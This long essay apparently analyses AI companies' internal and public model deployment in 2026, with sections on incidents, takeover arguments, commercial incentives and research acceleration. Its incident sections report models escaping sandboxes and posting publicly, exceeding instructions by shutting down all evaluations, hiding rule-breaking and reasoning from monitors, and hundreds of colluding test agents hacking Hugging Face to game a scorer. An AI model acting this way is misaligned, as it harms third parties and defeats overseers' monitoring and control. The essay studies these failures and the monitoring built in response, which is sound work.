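The most worrying behaviour appeared afterwards, in monitored everyday use. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions of the model. In one test, the model broke out of a restricted computer as instructed, but then published details of how it had done so on public websites without being asked. When a researcher told it to stop one evaluation, it shut down all similar evaluations across the company, despite specific warnings to be careful. In fewer than one interaction in 100,000, early versions broke a rule and then tried to hide it.

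Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its assigned tasks by unwanted means and had no hidden goal. The company saw no clear case of concealment in the final version. But it acknowledged that it had not known how risky the early versions were when it first let staff use them.

Part of the explanation is that a review may cover too few interactions to catch rare misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves seriously once in every 100,000 interactions, a review of 10,000 has about a 10% chance of including even one case. Reviewers would need about 300,000 interactions for a 95% chance. A company whose staff generate a million interactions should expect ten incidents. The numbers are made up, but Anthropic gave the same reason in general terms, saying that many of the worst behaviours were too rare to find without a large number of transcripts.

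The review had other weaknesses. Its automated tester could not convincingly imitate the long working sessions that worried Anthropic most. A small group of testers also can't use a model in as many ways as a whole company does, and the 24-hour limit led them to concentrate on blatant failures. Testers also can't assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. In about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioural tests, Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview had privately considered whether it was being tested. Verma and Tkeshelashvili conclude that developers should keep testing models before use but rely mainly on staged access, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

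OpenAI had a similar experience with a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model misbehaved during limited internal use in ways that the company's tests had not predicted. On one task, it was told to post its results only on an internal messaging service, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and posted them on a public site. OpenAI withdrew the model from its staff, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring that follows a task from beginning to end. It then restored limited access.

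OpenAI concluded that developers should start with limited, monitored use and be ready to pause it. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, accepts this method if developers use each failure to find the underlying problem. If they only patch one symptom after another, thezvi argues, they are "sitting on a time bomb".

Internal use revealed these failures before most customers could encounter them, but the failures still happened, sometimes on working company systems and other people's websites.

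### The Hugging Face break-in

A much larger failure came in July 2026, during OpenAI's cybersecurity testing. The company had tens of thousands of agents working on ExploitGym, a collection of exercises in attacking software. Each agent was one copy of a model working on one task, and OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

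Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring.

The agents' main motive seems to have been cheating. Many of them had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents had quickly worked out how to produce the required answers without solving the exercises, but they believed that the automatic scorer would also check their method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the scorer. The scorer made no such check, so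 the attack didn't help them. Some agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task and joined in anyway, while others refused.

OpenAI had never intended to release the model that did most of this. Greenblatt (2026) estimates in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent communicating in an unauthorised way and others reaching the internet without permission. A security alert on 27 June led staff to the same kind of activity, but those on call decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July, almost eight weeks after an agent first reached the internet.

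OpenAI already used software to monitor models' written reasoning for signs of trouble in most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not in these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI now requires such monitoring in all tests that give tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The extra computing adds about 20% to the cost of running the monitored models. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

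This kind of monitoring works only if models write down what they are doing. Anonymous sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a cover story for the people monitoring them.

METR had limited time and access. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded the earlier incidents in training and the company's own response. It could also redact non-public information. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from the redactions METR had marked.

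The break-in is strong evidence that a model can do serious damage outside the company without going on sale, but it is not evidence that releasing the model would have been safer. The agents were taking a test that OpenAI would also have wanted to run before a release, and they escaped because the test environment had flaws. The problem was not unique to OpenAI, since Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

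### The argument against delaying only the release

A developer that delays a model's public release but keeps using the model addresses only part of the danger. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that such a delay may even do harm, though the author calls the post's recommendation tentative. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published the post in about late June 2026, four months after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview.

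The post is mainly about the risk of an AI takeover, in which a misaligned model, or a small group of people who control a model, gains power over everyone else. The argument runs as follows:

1. A company's staff get a new model before the public does and use it to build a better one.
2. Once a model can do this research by itself, its aims determine the aims of its successor. If it is misaligned, or serves only a few people, its successor will be too.
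3. When a successor is capable of a takeover, people will find it very hard to prevent its release. It could appear safe in tests, outmanoeuvre its opponents or escape, and competition would push the company to release it anyway.
4. The best time to intervene is therefore before the earlier model takes over the research. A safety check at the successor's public release comes too late.
5. If a company delays public releases in the meantime, outsiders have to manage with weaker models. They have less warning of what is coming, less power relative to the company, and fewer tools for safety research and for coordinating a response.

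The author concludes that a company shouldn't delay public release unless it also slows development and internal deployment.

In the *AI 2027* scenario, a model called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5, and in 2030 one of its descendants kills off humanity. Intervening in 2030 would be years too late. The scenario illustrates the argument about timing, but it isn't evidence that events would happen in this order.

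If a takeover would happen as the author describes, a check at release can't be the main defence. But it doesn't follow that delaying a release does harm. That depends on whether outsiders lose more by waiting than the delay protects.

The claim that a model's aims determine its successor's is strongest when the model does all the research alone. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview could not yet do this or dramatically speed up the research, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. As long as people still choose what to train and examine the results, they can reject a bad successor.

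There is also little evidence so far that models have aims they might pass on. Verma and Tkeshelashvili describe tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos Preview did not sabotage research on its own initiative. But when testers placed it in the middle of an act of sabotage, it continued about twice as often as earlier models, usually covertly.

The claim that people could not prevent a release is even harder to test, because it concerns a model much more capable than the people overseeing it, and no existing case resembles that. A company can still stop the release of a current model, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after poor results in alignment tests.

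For a model that can do all or nearly all AI research by itself, the author would go further and have the company release it to the public before using it for research internally. If the model would be unacceptably dangerous in either setting, perhaps the company shouldn't train it. The author doubts that a limited release such as Project Glasswing is a good substitute, because too few people would learn what the model can do.

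The history of Mythos Preview is a reason for caution about releasing models first. The severe incidents all involved early versions, and Anthropic changed the model's training in response. If the public had received the model at the same time as the staff, customers would have encountered those failures too. The author accepts that internal use helps a company judge a model's alignment, but would prefer it to start with work that matters less than AI research. For instance, a company could let staff use a new model for office work and ordinary programming, then release it, and only afterwards let it work on its successor.

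### Misuse, rivals and a wider slowdown

The author concedes that delaying a release reduces misuse in the short term. Over the next one to five years the effect is less clear, because people learn about a model's dangers by using it, and a wider release lets more defenders prepare. In the long run, the author expects delay to do more harm than good. The worst threats may then come from technologies that don't exist yet, so general preparedness would matter more than any specific defence.

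In June, the author thought that Mythos Preview posed no significant risk of global catastrophe and that Anthropic should probably have released it soon after training. But an attack can do great damage without being a global catastrophe, and an immediate release would also have deprived software maintainers of their head start. The author thought later models might force a real choice between preventing misuse and keeping the public up to date. That choice is closer now that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably break into a well-secured test network.

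A filtered release like that of Fable 5 avoids part of this conflict. The author also considers the opposite approach, in which companies permanently keep public models well behind their best ones so that defenders always have an advantage. Companies would have to give up a lot of revenue and stay disciplined for years. If they ever released the stronger models, the public would face a sudden jump in capability with little preparation.

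The author thinks the biggest drawback of public release may be that it helps rivals do research faster. Competitors can use a released model for their own AI research or copy some of its abilities by distillation, which speeds up the whole field and reduces the leader's advantage. The author guesses that the benefits of release are still larger, and suggests that companies could block the use of their models for frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun trying to do.

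If that block worked, though, only the developer could use the model to build its successor. The internal–public gap would close for most purposes but stay open for AI research, where the author thinks the danger lies. The public would know more about what the model could do, but would have no more influence over what the company built with it.

Delaying releases might also be a first step towards slowing development itself. The author thinks this is very possible, and asks people who support delay for this reason to say so. In August 2026, OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra and paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the models it planned to deploy. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August. But both decisions followed from the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's cyber abilities, so they don't show that delaying releases leads to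 slower development.

OpenAI has since paid more attention to the earlier stages. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, treats internal deployment as a separate stage with its own alignment tests and close monitoring.

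Holding back Mythos Preview in April had no obvious effect on Anthropic's development work, since the company had an updated model, Mythos 5, ready by June. By the author's rule, OpenAI therefore handled Astra better than Anthropic handled Mythos Preview.

Anthropic faces the same question again. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. The pause would satisfy the rule if Anthropic also slowed its training and its staff's use of new models. Otherwise, staff could keep using each new model to help build the next while everyone else worked with older ones.

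## When does a company profit by keeping its best model to itself?

An AI developer can earn money from a model in two ways. It can sell access, charging other businesses for each token their software exchanges with the model. Or it can sell its own products, such as a programming assistant or a contract review service, which let customers do one kind of work without giving them unrestricted use of the model. The large developers do both. A company that withholds its best model gives up the income from selling access to it, so it profits only if its products earn more because nobody else has the model.

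A company's engineers can use the withheld model to design and write software, then run the finished product on an older model that anyone can buy. Outsiders would find this advantage hard to detect, because they would see a better product without knowing which model had helped to make it.

### Why the size of the lead matters

In *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, published in Big Technology in late July 2026, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz challenged the assumption that AI companies will always sell access to their best models. Kantrowitz argued that a company's best strategy depends on how far ahead it is.

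If one or two companies have a long lead, they can sell access for far more than it costs to run the model. If several companies have equally good models, none of them can charge much for access, and most of the profit goes to whoever builds the best products or owns the computers that run the models. A company with a narrow lead will soon have to compete on products anyway, so it may do better to keep its best model and build products that competitors can't match with older models. Kantrowitz thought OpenAI and Anthropic were in this position, with Google, Meta, SpaceX and Chinese makers of open-weight models close behind.

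A large lead can disappear within a year. According to Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model in September 2023, but a year later 14 companies had models that surpassed the original GPT-4. By then, users comparing answers from OpenAI's best model and Google's would have preferred OpenAI's only about 52% of the time. Many observers thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models, as economists expect when several companies sell nearly the same thing.

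Kantrowitz's advice to a company with a long lead is open to question, since such a company could also build unmatched products, and for longer. Selling access would probably still earn it more, because no company can think of every useful product, and charging a high price for access gives it a share of the profit from products others invent. But this reason weakens as models get better at developing products themselves.

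### The trade-off

Withholding a model pays if

*P* + *S* > *A* + *C*

where *P* is the extra profit from products while the company alone has the model, *S* is the value of the market share it keeps afterwards, *A* is the profit it would have made by selling access, and *C* is the value of the customers who leave for good. Each is measured against releasing the model at once, so *A* leaves out whatever the company still earns by selling access to older models.

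Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company needs two months to build products with its new model. After that, each further month of exclusivity brings $300 million in extra product profit and wins lasting market share worth $200 million. From the first day, the company forgoes $200 million a month in profit from selling access to the model. Few customers leave at first, but more do as the wait gets longer, so the permanent loss is $20 million times the square of the number of months it withholds the model.

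| Months of exclusivity | Extra product profit (*P*) | Lasting share won (*S*) | Access profit forgone (*A*) | Customers lost for good (*C*) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $300m | $200m | $600m | $180m | −$280m |
| 5 | $900m | $600m | $1,000m | $500m | 0 |
| 7 | $1,500m | $1,000m | $1,400m | $980m | +$120m |
| 10 | $2,400m | $1,600m | $2,000m | $2,000m | 0 |
| 12 | $3,000m | $2,000m | $2,400m | $2,880m | −$280m |

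This company gains only if it withholds the model for between five and ten months. Over a shorter period, its products don't have time to make up for the lost sales, and over a longer one, too many customers leave. If access would have earned just 10% more, $220 million a month instead of $200 million, withholding would lose money however long it lasted.

The company can't be sure of getting its seven months, either. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a rival starts selling an equally good model after four months. The company would then release its own model immediately, with a loss of $120 million. Since it would otherwise have gained $120 million, the plan earns nothing on average.

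Real companies don't publish these quantities, but investors have tried to judge how long market share lasts. PitchBook's investor note *Anthropic* (2026) estimated that a benchmark lead loses half its value in six to twelve months, while the cost of switching suppliers does not fall. Many customers have built Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, into their systems for testing and releasing software, so they won't drop it just because another model scores better. Switching costs therefore make the market share won by a good product more valuable, but they also make lost customers harder to win back.

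### Copying and computing capacity

A company that isn't trying to win a market with its products may have other commercial reasons to restrict a model. The Economist's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are locking up their latest models* described some of them on 16 April 2026, nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Rivals can't easily distil a model they can't use, so withholding it may lengthen the company's lead. In February, Anthropic complained of "industrial-scale" distillation of its models by three Chinese companies. But withholding a model is an expensive defence, because it also turns away every honest customer. Anthropic later tried a cheaper defence, a filter against distillation in Fable 5.

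Computing capacity was also scarce. Anthropic had begun limiting how much customers could use Claude at busy times. It charged five times as much for Mythos Preview as for Opus 4.6, then its best public model. If those prices were proportional to the cost of running each model, a fully used data centre would have earned about as much from Opus 4.6 as from Mythos Preview. Anthropic would have lost little by withholding the newer model, as long as it had enough customers for the older one.

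This reason has since become less persuasive. By November, Anthropic charged vetted customers about a third as much for Mythos 5.2 as it had for Mythos Preview. Computing capacity was still short, but Anthropic bought more. The company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, after a profit of $974 million in the second. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that the company mainly blamed capacity bought under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term deals. A company that wanted an excuse to sell less access could have cited the shortage instead of buying more capacity.

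### Competing with customers

The Economist also thought that restricting a model shifts power from application makers to model developers. Businesses like the programming tool Cursor partly because it lets them switch between models from different companies. But Cursor's makers can't adapt it to a model they can't use, so some customers may choose Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex instead.

AI developers already compete with the businesses that buy access to their models. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) attributes this to the cost of data centres. J.P. Morgan estimated that investors would need $650 billion a year in revenue from AI products to earn a 10% return on the planned construction. If models are becoming interchangeable, their developers will seek that revenue from applications. When Anthropic released tools for legal and financial work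 in February 2026, shares in RELX and Thomson Reuters, which sell specialised services to those professions, fell sharply.

According to the investment firm Menlo Ventures, cited by Brookings, Anthropic had 40% of the enterprise market at the end of 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Brookings puts that market at $37 billion, but the shares can't be shares of that total, because 40% of it would be $14.8 billion and Anthropic's entire 2025 revenue was $4.6 billion, according to Sacra's investor profile *Anthropic*. The $37 billion probably includes much more than access to models. In programming tools, Claude Code, Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot together held more than 70% of the market, in roughly equal shares. Cursor had built much of its business on Anthropic's models.

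Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use its models to build a competing product or service. OpenAI and Google forbid customers to develop competing models, which is narrower. Anthropic has enforced its policy at least three times:

- In 2025 it cut off Windsurf, a start-up with a programming tool, when OpenAI was reported to be about to buy it. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI.
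- In August 2025 it cut off OpenAI itself, which had been comparing Claude with GPT-5 before GPT-5's launch.
- In January 2026 it blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through Cursor to speed up its own development.

In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) treat the Windsurf case as a dominant supplier disabling a competitor. Anthropic was willing to give up a customer to protect its position. But in each of the three cases, it was trying to keep Claude from another developer of frontier models or from a company that such a developer was expected to buy, which is weaker evidence that it would withhold a model from application makers in general. All three customers also lost access to models that everyone else could still buy.

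In March 2026, Brookings doubted that cutting off competitors would work, because an excluded business could switch to an equally capable model from another American company or to a cheap Chinese one. That argument could fail if all three leading developers excluded the same competitors, although the Chinese models would remain. The law would do little to prevent such exclusion, since American companies can often refuse to deal with competitors, even if they have a monopoly.

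Customers have begun to move. Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on open weights from the Chinese company Moonshot. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched Claude for Legal, according to Sacra's summary of a Forbes report. Anthropic lost that business by entering the market, even though it hadn't withheld anything.

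### The cost of giving up access

Anthropic depends heavily on selling access to its models. In the first nine months of 2026, customers who paid by usage brought in $26.3 billion, or 79% of its revenue, and subscriptions brought in the rest. Not all of that usage revenue would be at risk if Anthropic kept its best model to itself, because it includes revenue from older models and some use of Anthropic's own products. But its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue, and losing even one could outweigh the profits from several new products.

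Anthropic's third-quarter results give some idea of how quickly customers react to weaker models. Revenue grew 47% to $17 billion, after growing 144% in the second quarter. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) links the slowdown to models that had fallen behind OpenAI's in practical use, though seasonal demand may have contributed. Price cuts and discounts also cost Anthropic about $600 million between the two quarters. A company that sold only its second-best model would deliberately put itself in a similar position.

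Delay also uses up the months in which a model is worth most. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) points out that frontier models lose their value within months, as newer ones appear. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Willison (2026) quotes, made the same point in June about government limits on releases. He argued that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months after its release, and that nobody builds a $100 billion data centre to serve a hundred approved companies.

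Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing. Of that, $69.8 billion is due in the year after September 2026, slightly more than the company would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so it could survive a bad year. But it has committed to far more capacity than it could pay for without a great many customers.

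Investors add to the pressure to sell access. Kantrowitz thought that hoarding would "likely demolish" income from selling access just as OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public, though investors might welcome it later if the products did well. In September, both companies were still trying to convince investors that they were growing quickly and governments that their models were safe. Anthropic was also trying to make its best models easier to buy. That month it updated Fable and Mythos in response to complaints about their cost, their handling of customers' data and their refusal of legitimate requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

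Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November, but shareholders can't simply order it to sell more. Its founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and the law requires the company to weigh shareholders' interests against a public benefit. The founders could therefore withhold a model, for safety or for private advantage, even if shareholders objected or lost money. Shareholders who objected could still sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money.

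Competition also limits how long a company could profit from withholding its best model. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it had the leading programming tool and record scores on programming benchmarks. Yet Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, as widely considered equal to Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's best generally available model. Anthropic still had Mythos Preview in reserve, but the model it was selling to most customers had no clear advantage. Open-weight models follow some months later and limit what anyone can charge for older models.

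### Altman's disavowal

Sam Altman rejected hoarding in an interview the week Kantrowitz's article appeared. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he said, adding that "concentration of power with AI is a terrifying thing". He repeated the concern in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). In its statement of principles, *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI rejects a future in which a few institutions control most of AI's capability.

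These statements make a later reversal more embarrassing, but they neither oblige OpenAI to release any particular model nor limit how long it may withhold one. They also matched its commercial interests at the time. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August, and the company was preparing to sell shares. A better test would be a model that OpenAI could safely release but would earn more by withholding.

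### The known cases

There is no known case of a company withholding a frontier model mainly for profit. Mythos Preview brought Anthropic some commercial benefits, including publicity. The Economist reported that an Asian bank's board called in its chief executive to ask how the bank could join Project Glasswing. But the model's hacking ability was real, and Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, a business analysis, accepted that the cautious roll-out was justified. Anthropic began selling Fable 5 to the public two months after the announcement, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to keep the technology for its own products.

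In June 2026, OpenAI initially offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, but it did so at the US government's request, according to a company statement quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *The AI Industry as You Know It Died Today*. OpenAI lost a product it had planned to sell when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

Keeping Model 2 internal comes closest to hoarding, because Anthropic's staff relied on the model and the company did not cite danger as its reason for withholding it. But nobody has shown that the model gave Anthropic's products a competitive advantage.

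People inside the companies seem to expect commercial pressure to encourage releasing models rather than withholding them. The employees who told Mills in November that executives might put profit before safety were worried about the release of dangerous models. Anthropic's spokesperson likewise said the company might hold back "even when it costs us".

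## How far does exclusive use speed up a company's own research?

A model that earns nothing from customers can still be worth keeping for internal use if it helps the company's staff build a better one. AI research automation means using AI models to do the work of building better AI models. Researchers think of a change to how they train a model, write code to test it, run the experiment and decide what to try next. A more capable model can speed up each of these steps, so the company finishes its next model sooner. If it withholds that one too, its staff start the next round with an even better model, while everyone else still has an older one.

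In the complete form of this loop, called recursive self-improvement, models design their successors without human help. No company has reached that point, but a company can gain on its rivals long before then if it gets more help from its models than they get from theirs.

### How a lead grows

Suppose a company does research at *s* times its rivals' speed. In *t* months it does as much as they do in *st* months, so its lead grows by (*s* − 1)*t* months. A company that starts three months ahead and works 1.5 times as fast will be nine months ahead after a year. At *s* = 1.1 it would be 4.2 months ahead, and at *s* = 2, 15 months.

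The feedback loop can also make *s* rise. Suppose the first withheld model makes the company 1.5 times as fast, so that it does six months' work in four. The model it builds in that time makes the company twice as fast, so the next six months' work takes three. Over those seven months the lead grows from three months to eight, compared with 6.5 if *s* had stayed at 1.5.

All this assumes that the rivals never speed up. In practice, a rival three months behind should have an equally good model about three months later, and that model should help the rival's researchers just as much. The table uses a three-month lead and *s* = 1.5, and varies when rivals build or buy an equally good model.

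| Rivals get an equally good model | Lead after a year, in months of work at the old pace | Months rivals then need to do that work |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 3 | 2 |
| After 3 months | 4.5 | 3 |
| After 6 months | 6 | 4 |
| Not within the year | 9 | 9 |

If rivals get the model after three months, the company is ahead by more work than before, but rivals can now do that work in three months, so its lead is still three months. In general, a company with a lead of *L* months that has a model to itself for *k* months ends up (*L* + (*s* − 1)*k*)/*s* months ahead, where *s* is the factor by which the model speeds up research. This is more than *L* only if *k* is more than *L*, so exclusive use lengthens a lead only when it lasts longer than the lead the company already had. A shorter period of exclusive use limits how much the lead shrinks. In this example, the lead would have shrunk to two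 months if the company had released the model at once.

### Computing limits and leaked ideas

Researchers with a very fast assistant still have to wait for their experiments to run. A 16-week project might need eight weeks of computer time for experiments and eight weeks of human work. A model that does the human work eight times as fast would shorten the project to nine weeks, making *s* about 1.8. Even a model that did the human work instantly could only double the speed.

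The parts of a process that haven't sped up limit how fast the whole can go, which engineers call Amdahl's law. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models at the company now write so much code that human review has become a bottleneck. Where computing power is the limit, a company can buy more computers or choose its experiments better so that it needs to run fewer.

Ideas also leak between rivals, who read papers, hire each other's staff and study each other's products. Sometimes it helps just to know that an approach worked. If rivals recover a tenth of the gap each month in these ways, a company with *s* = 1.5 can never get more than five months ahead, because at five months it loses half a month of lead every month, as much as it gains. If it started three months ahead, it would be 4.4 months ahead after a year, instead of nine without leaks.

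### Anthropic's figures and METR's assessment

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase, and a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that the eightfold increase still implies coding agents more than doubled researchers' output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

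In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff to compare their output using Mythos Preview with what they would produce without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, and there are general reasons to distrust such surveys. METR (2026) had found that an earlier staff survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, its framing and people's difficulty in judging their own speed.

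The March survey is still interesting because Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview at the time. But to measure the benefit of exclusive use, the company would have had to ask staff to compare Mythos Preview with the best model its rivals could buy. If that model would have tripled their output, Mythos Preview made them only a third more productive than that model would have.

Models are weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unproductive path, and asked models what they would have done instead. Another model, which was shown how the session turned out, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the human's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it judged the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

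METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

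Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the change.

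Outsiders can't check most of this and have to take METR's word for the result, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers, which is a fair reason if ideas leak as easily as the industry believes.

Anthropic's public account was a little more reassuring than its private one. In August the company told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, which METR read, the company called it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. These estimates are too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and two to matter.

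Neither number is *s*, because METR compared Anthropic with its own past, while *s* compares it with its rivals today, which also have AI assistants. If Anthropic now works at twice its old pace and a rival that used to match it works at 1.6 times that pace, *s* is 1.25 and Anthropic's lead grows by three months a year. Mistaking METR's result for *s* would suggest twelve months.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

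OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every human workday. Before June, the agents had worked fewer total hours than the people. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. OpenAI gave no overall figure for how much its research sped up.

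These figures measure how much work OpenAI gave its agents, and some of that work was surely wasted. In the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company also had far more computing power by then. OpenAI believed agents were meaningfully accelerating its research, but expected overall progress to rise more slowly than these figures.

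In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI had automated some parts of the work. The Decrypt article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that AI was writing most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computing and organisational investment.

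Less than two months later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, explains that Kavukcuoglu meant AI that helps researchers design, tune and debug new models, and did not claim that the process runs by itself. Google had released four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November.

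Both statements could be true. AI might help a company turn one generation of research into four products quickly without making the next generation arrive sooner, and the October report covered an earlier period. But the report is better evidence about the size of the effect, because it used measurements and Kavukcuoglu gave no figure in the interview. The report also shows that the amount of code a model writes is a poor guide to research speed, since Google's models wrote most of its code without any visible change in the trend.

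### Choosing experiments

If computing power is the main limit on research, a model helps most by choosing experiments well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill with eight open-ended research tasks, such as selecting data to train a small language model. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results. The same second model wrote and ran the code in every attempt, so that differences in programming skill would not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single AI chip.

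Twenty-four human experts attempted the same tasks under the same conditions, with at least two experts on each task. The researchers compared each model with the best human attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, matching the experts with 2.3 times less computing. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results varied greatly between tasks. On average, an Opus 5.5 run cost $282 and a human attempt cost $9,123.

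Since December 2025, the best models' efficiency on this test has doubled about every three months. At that rate, a company whose staff had a model 105 days before the public, as Anthropic's did with Mythos Preview, would choose experiments about 2.2 times as efficiently as its customers. Given the uncertainty in the trend, that figure could be anywhere from 1.6 to 4.1. But the quality of the final results, regardless of how much computing a model used, has doubled only every 14.6 months. By that measure, a 105-day head start gives an advantage of about 18%.

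Real research is also harder than these tasks, where a model could check its progress quickly and cheaply. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, an older model, Opus 5.0, became about half as efficient, though with so few tasks this could be chance. TasteVal does not test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving. None of the 540 model submissions the researchers classified contained a genuinely new component, but none of the experts' did either.

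Anthropic sells Opus 5.5 to the public, so most of its rivals can buy the skill that the study measured. The study therefore shows that AI can improve a laboratory's research, but provides little evidence of how much a laboratory gains by keeping a model to itself.

Jaffe and Sherburn also used an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues to examine whether the feedback loop could sustain itself. Cunningham estimates that improvements in AI raise research effort by about 58% of what the loop would need. Including the gain from better-chosen experiments makes the loop self-sustaining under most of the assumptions Cunningham considers plausible, but only if AI runs the whole laboratory. If a third of research spending still goes to people, the loop sustains itself only under the more favourable assumptions, and never when experiments take up more than about 30% of spending.

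### The dispute over Fable 5

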